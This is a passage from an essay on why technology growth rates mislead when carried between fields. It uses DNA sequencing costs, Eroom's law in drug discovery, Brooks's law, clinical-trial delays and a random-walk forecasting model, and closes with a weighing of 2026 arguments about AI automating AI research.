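The forecasts were less accurate the further their subject was from the original sequencing curve, at least as far as writing DNA, beyond which there are no numbers to compare. But the misses were largest where a forecast needed many more doublings, whatever its subject. IQVIA and Birney both forecast how many people's DNA would be analysed by 2025, within about a year of each other. IQVIA expected the total to grow by about a third and was right, while Birney's estimate needed roughly a fortyfold increase. Even within sequencing, extending the 2007–2011 cost trend to 2022 would have produced a forecast that was wrong by a factor of about five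 million.

Ten forecasts are also too few to measure this effect, and they aren't a fair sample, because most of them became well known and a prediction of two billion genomes attracts more attention than one of steady growth. Some were targets meant to attract money, so the forecasters had reason to aim high. The three forecasts of how many people would be sequenced all failed for much the same reasons, so they count for less than three separate tests. A better sample would include every paper from a single year, say 2012, that used NHGRI's cost curve to make a dated prediction, however unremarkable the prediction.

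## Why a growth rate from one field fails in another

After 2007, the price of sequencing DNA fell sharply, while the price of synthesizing it fell far more slowly and then stalled, even though many of the same scientists wanted both. A growth rate depends on the conditions that produced it, so a forecaster can check whether those conditions exist in a new field before applying the rate there.

### Famous curves are the steep ones

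People who want an analogy for a young programme usually think of computer chips or DNA sequencing, whose curves became famous because they were so steep. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, including ordinary ones such as beer, milk and polystyrene. The rates in the table are yearly falls in the natural logarithm of cost, so 0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year.

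| Technology | Yearly rate of fall | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 23 months |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 7 years |
| Median of all 66 | about 0.06 | 12 years |
| Nuclear electricity | cost rose by 0.13 | – |

None of the 61 technologies outside the top five improved faster than 0.12 a year. A technology improving at the DNA sequencing rate becomes about 4,400 times cheaper in ten years, compared with 1.8 times at the median rate. Even the median may overstate typical progress, because failed products seldom leave long cost records.

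A forecaster can check a growth rate taken from another field by asking how they found the curve behind it, and what rates they would see in a list of curves chosen without regard to steepness.

### Better tools and more expensive drugs

The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, falling roughly a hundredfold in total. In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards).

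The tools of drug discovery improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of screening molecules against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. A forecast of the supply of medicines based on any of these trends would have got the direction wrong.

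Scannell and Bosley argue that a laboratory test only predicts what a drug will do in patients, and that the quality of the prediction matters more than the number of molecules tested. They measure quality by the correlation between molecules' scores in the test and their performance in people. In their model, a change of 0.1 in that correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number tested.

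Suppose molecules' test scores and their performance in patients both follow a bell curve, and a company develops the best-scoring molecule out of 1,000. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, that molecule will on average be 1.62 standard deviations better than a typical one in patients. Testing 10,000 molecules raises this to 1.93, but so does increasing the correlation to 0.6 and testing only the original 1,000. If the correlation drops to 0.4, the company would have to test more than 20 times as many molecules to get back to 1.62.

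In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell suggests why the tests got worse. Good tests, such as trying antibiotics on infected animals, led to good drugs. When the patents expired, those drugs became cheap, and companies had less reason to look for better ones. Their success therefore pushed them towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the tests predict poorly.

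The trend since 2010 is harder to read. Scannell describes a modest improvement, with approvals roughly doubling from the earlier 20 to 30 a year, but many of the new drugs treat rare diseases, so each helps fewer patients. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that a later update by Scannell shows the old trend continuing. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost at more than $3.5 billion per new drug and finds no lasting turnaround. Deloitte projects an average return of 7.0% on large companies' late-stage drugs in 2025, up from 5.9%, but a few companies with new obesity and diabetes drugs pulled up that average, and the median company's return was only 4.0%.

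Counting drug candidates would still mislead, because the number in development rose fourfold, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025 (Fierce Biotech, *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*), while approvals only doubled. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reported in September that AI had not yet closed this gap.

Approvals are an imperfect measure too, since a Covid-19 vaccine used by billions counts the same as a drug that barely helps anyone. But they are much closer to what patients want than the number of molecules screened. A forecaster looking at a fast-growing activity should ask how many more finished results there would be if that activity became free.

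### Work that more people can't speed up

The genome project could add a sequencing centre and get more sequence. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why software is different. In one of his examples, three programmers have nine person-months of work left and two months to do it, so their manager brings in two more. One of the original three spends the first month training them. At least seven person-months of work then remain, but five people can do only five in the month that is left, so the project will still be late.

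Research is hard to divide among people when each step depends on the result of the last, or when everyone has to understand the whole problem. It is even harder to divide when the programme has no agreed end point, because nobody knows how much work there is. Cyc had this problem because Lenat kept revising his estimate of how much knowledge it needed.

It is therefore worth asking the people doing the work whether twice as many of them would finish in half the time, and asking two outsiders to write separate definitions of "finished".

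### Waiting for patients

Some steps take a fixed time no matter how good the tools are. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* estimates that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and that about 10% of drugs that enter the first stage of human trials are approved.

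Suppose a drug needs four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and regulatory review. If laboratory work doubles in speed every year, the total falls from twelve years to ten, then nine, then eight and a half. It never gets below eight, even though someone watching only the laboratory would see exponential progress.

Sending more drug candidates into trials doesn't help much if the trials can't expand. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) predicts that AI will create a queue at Phase 2, where companies find out whether a drug seems to work in patients. Laws and physics also impose delays, such as a public consultation period or the time concrete takes to set. A forecaster can find these delays by asking how long the work would take if every person and machine in the programme were infinitely fast.

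### Who pays for the next doubling

Drug companies kept finding new medicines during the decades of Eroom's law because they kept spending more. Munos (2009) examined about 1,200 drugs approved since 1950 and found that companies' output had been essentially constant. If the cost per drug doubles every nine years, constant output requires spending to double at the same rate.

Rising profits paid for this for a long time, but costs rose faster. According to Scannell, the industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s. Research spending now exceeds profits, and returns to investors have been falling since around 2000. A chart of yearly approvals would not have shown these changes.

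AI's inputs are growing much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimated that hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost $9.5 trillion in ten years, which no company could pay. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says AI infrastructure already accounted for most of America's economic growth at the end of 2025. So it makes sense to calculate the yearly cost at the end of any forecast and name someone who could pay it.

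### The complexity brake

Many of these problems came up in an October 2011 exchange. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that Kurzweil's forecast of superhuman AI by about 2045 was too early. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning.

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
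2. To get that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in science, and copying one or building an equivalent from scratch is also unlikely by then.

They supported the third premise with what they called the complexity brake. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons. In the research production equation, this would mean a negative φ.

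In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered Allen partly by pointing to the genome project's critics, who had given up on it when it was 1% complete. He had already applied the comparison to the brain in an interview with ACM Ubiquity. He said that a scientist who counts the unexplained details of a neuron and forecasts a century of work is assuming that the pace and tools won't change. It took fifteen years to sequence HIV, but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus.

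The genome example is a good reply to someone who has merely extended the current pace. It doesn't answer the complexity brake, which is the claim that the remaining work gets more complicated as research advances. Sequencing the first half of the genome didn't make the second half more complicated, and the number of letters left was known throughout.

Kurzweil also argued that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the design can't be endlessly complicated. But a limit on the length of the instructions doesn't limit the effort needed to understand what they build. Researchers have both the genome and the wiring diagram of the roundworm, for example, and still can't fully predict its behaviour.

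Allen and Greaves's first premise has held up, since faster chips produced little until researchers found networks and training methods that could use them. The complexity brake also describes biology fairly well. Markov Bio reports that the number of cells per study in the Human Cell Atlas, a project to map the body's cell types, has been growing tenfold about every three years, but that medical progress hasn't accelerated to match.

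They were wrong to be pessimistic about building AI from scratch. They thought that AI programs were too narrow and brittle to lead to general ability, but AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, even though nobody first worked out how the brain does it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected within days that engineers can build things they don't understand. That was right, although Cannon had in mind scanning and simulating brains, which nobody has managed for a human.

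Kurzweil's optimism about AI looks more justified than it did in 2011, but his genome argument doesn't, because progress since then has come from training networks on huge amounts of data, not from decoding the brain. Whether superhuman AI will arrive by 2045 is still open. The complexity brake may also apply to AI systems themselves, since researchers are finding them hard to explain.

### Starting from many technologies

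Instead of picking one analogy, a forecaster can begin with the whole range of rates and then adjust for the programme's own record. Farmer and Lafond offer a way to calculate how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and nₜ is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher level, whereas in an ordinary trend-line model the cost returns to the line.

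The forecast extends the average change of the last m years for another τ years. Its expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same m changes. The τ inside the last bracket comes from new shocks piling up. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the drift on limited data, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. With m = 5, a ten-year forecast has a typical error five times as large as a one-year forecast.

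Farmer and Lafond tested this with hindcasts. They dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement and made 6,391 forecasts for the other 53, up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could account for this excess by assuming that each shock partly carries over into the next year. Longer records gave better forecasts. There was some evidence that progress beyond eleven years was slower than forecast.

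The test was easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks, which makes their rates less reliable. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Farmer and Lafond's method with Wright's law, by which cost falls as total production grows. It found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

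Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) gives a reason to treat computing separately. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel recruited by Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, against less than half in other fields. He attributed the difference largely to decades of steady improvement in the cost and capability of components, which made many applications feasible. This is one list by two authors, but it suggests that a growth rate like computing's is more believable for a programme that relies mainly on such components.

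### A worked example

Suppose that for five years a team has recorded the cost of explaining one behaviour of a neural network. The logarithm of the cost has fallen by an average of 0.50 a year, the same rate as for transistors, with yearly shocks of about 0.40.

If the trend continues for ten years, an explanation will become 148 times cheaper. But the formula's 95% range, before allowing for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, runs from 65,000 times cheaper to three times more expensive, so five good years can't rule out a decade without progress.

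A forecaster can use the growth rates of known technologies to estimate whether a programme is fast or slow. To keep the arithmetic simple, the forecaster sorts these technologies into five fast ones that improve by 0.50 a year and 61 slow ones that improve by 0.06. Before seeing any data, the forecaster gives the programme a 5 in 66 chance, or 8%, of being fast. If the shocks are 0.40 in both groups, three years at the observed pace are about 6 times as likely for a fast programme as for a slow one, which raises the chance to 34%. Five years at that pace are about 21 times as likely, which raises it to 63%.

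The forecast then gives a 63% chance that explanations become about 148 times cheaper in ten years and a 37% chance that they become only about twice as cheap. Someone who thinks the programme resembles computing can start with a higher figure than 8%. Steadier yearly falls in cost would also show sooner which of the two outcomes is happening. Either way, the forecaster has to state how much of the optimism comes from the programme's own record and how much from the analogy.

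### From theorems to AI research

In 2026, people began using the speed of AI progress in mathematics to predict progress in other fields. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel, a podcaster, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

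Mathematics is an obviously selective example, since AI has advanced this fast in few other fields. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to check. But Patel chose mathematics because a computer can check a proof, and he thinks AI research also offers many measures that a computer can check.

He also argues that AI research suits current systems better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, which a pile of proofs may not provide. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) imagines, but doesn't predict, a future in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a training method that works even if nobody knows why. This is a strong point because it makes counting successes less misleading in AI research than in mathematics.

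Some of Patel's direct evidence is weaker. Over one summer, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and a sevenfold rise in use could produce much less than a sevenfold rise in results.

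Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that AI can't game. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for text and images generally.

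The transformer's success in large models is encouraging, but people remember it because it carried over so well. Following Scannell and Bosley's model, one would take all the ideas that did well in small experiments and count how many still helped in the largest models. If results at the two scales are highly correlated, AI systems that generate a hundred times more ideas will find much better ones. If the correlation is low, or falls as researchers use up the easy improvements, most of the extra ideas will be wasted.

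Checking a result also costs far more than in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof cheaply, but testing a training method requires training a model. Patel says his study of whether data or network designs had done more to improve training used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing. Ten thousand experiments at the higher price would cost $1 billion. Companies can run smaller tests, but then they depend even more on the results carrying over to large models.

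Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this inference. He thinks there is too little evidence to expect better AI researchers to keep speeding up progress by large factors when computing power and real-world data are fixed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that their disagreement isn't huge and that either probability is high enough that a plan is needed.

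Erdil has forecast long timelines before. An earlier podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu, titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. That comparison is more relevant to Patel's claim about every field by 2030 than to his claim about AI research, because many fields have clinical trials or other slow steps.

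AI will probably become very good at well-defined research tasks because their results can be checked automatically, and Patel's evidence for this is much stronger than an analogy. But his dates also depend on the results of cheap experiments predicting the results of expensive ones. AI companies could test this by running a fixed number of experiments and recording what share of the improvements that AI finds in small models also works in the largest. A steady or rising share would support Patel's forecast. If the share fell as the number of ideas grew, AI research would be starting to resemble drug discovery.
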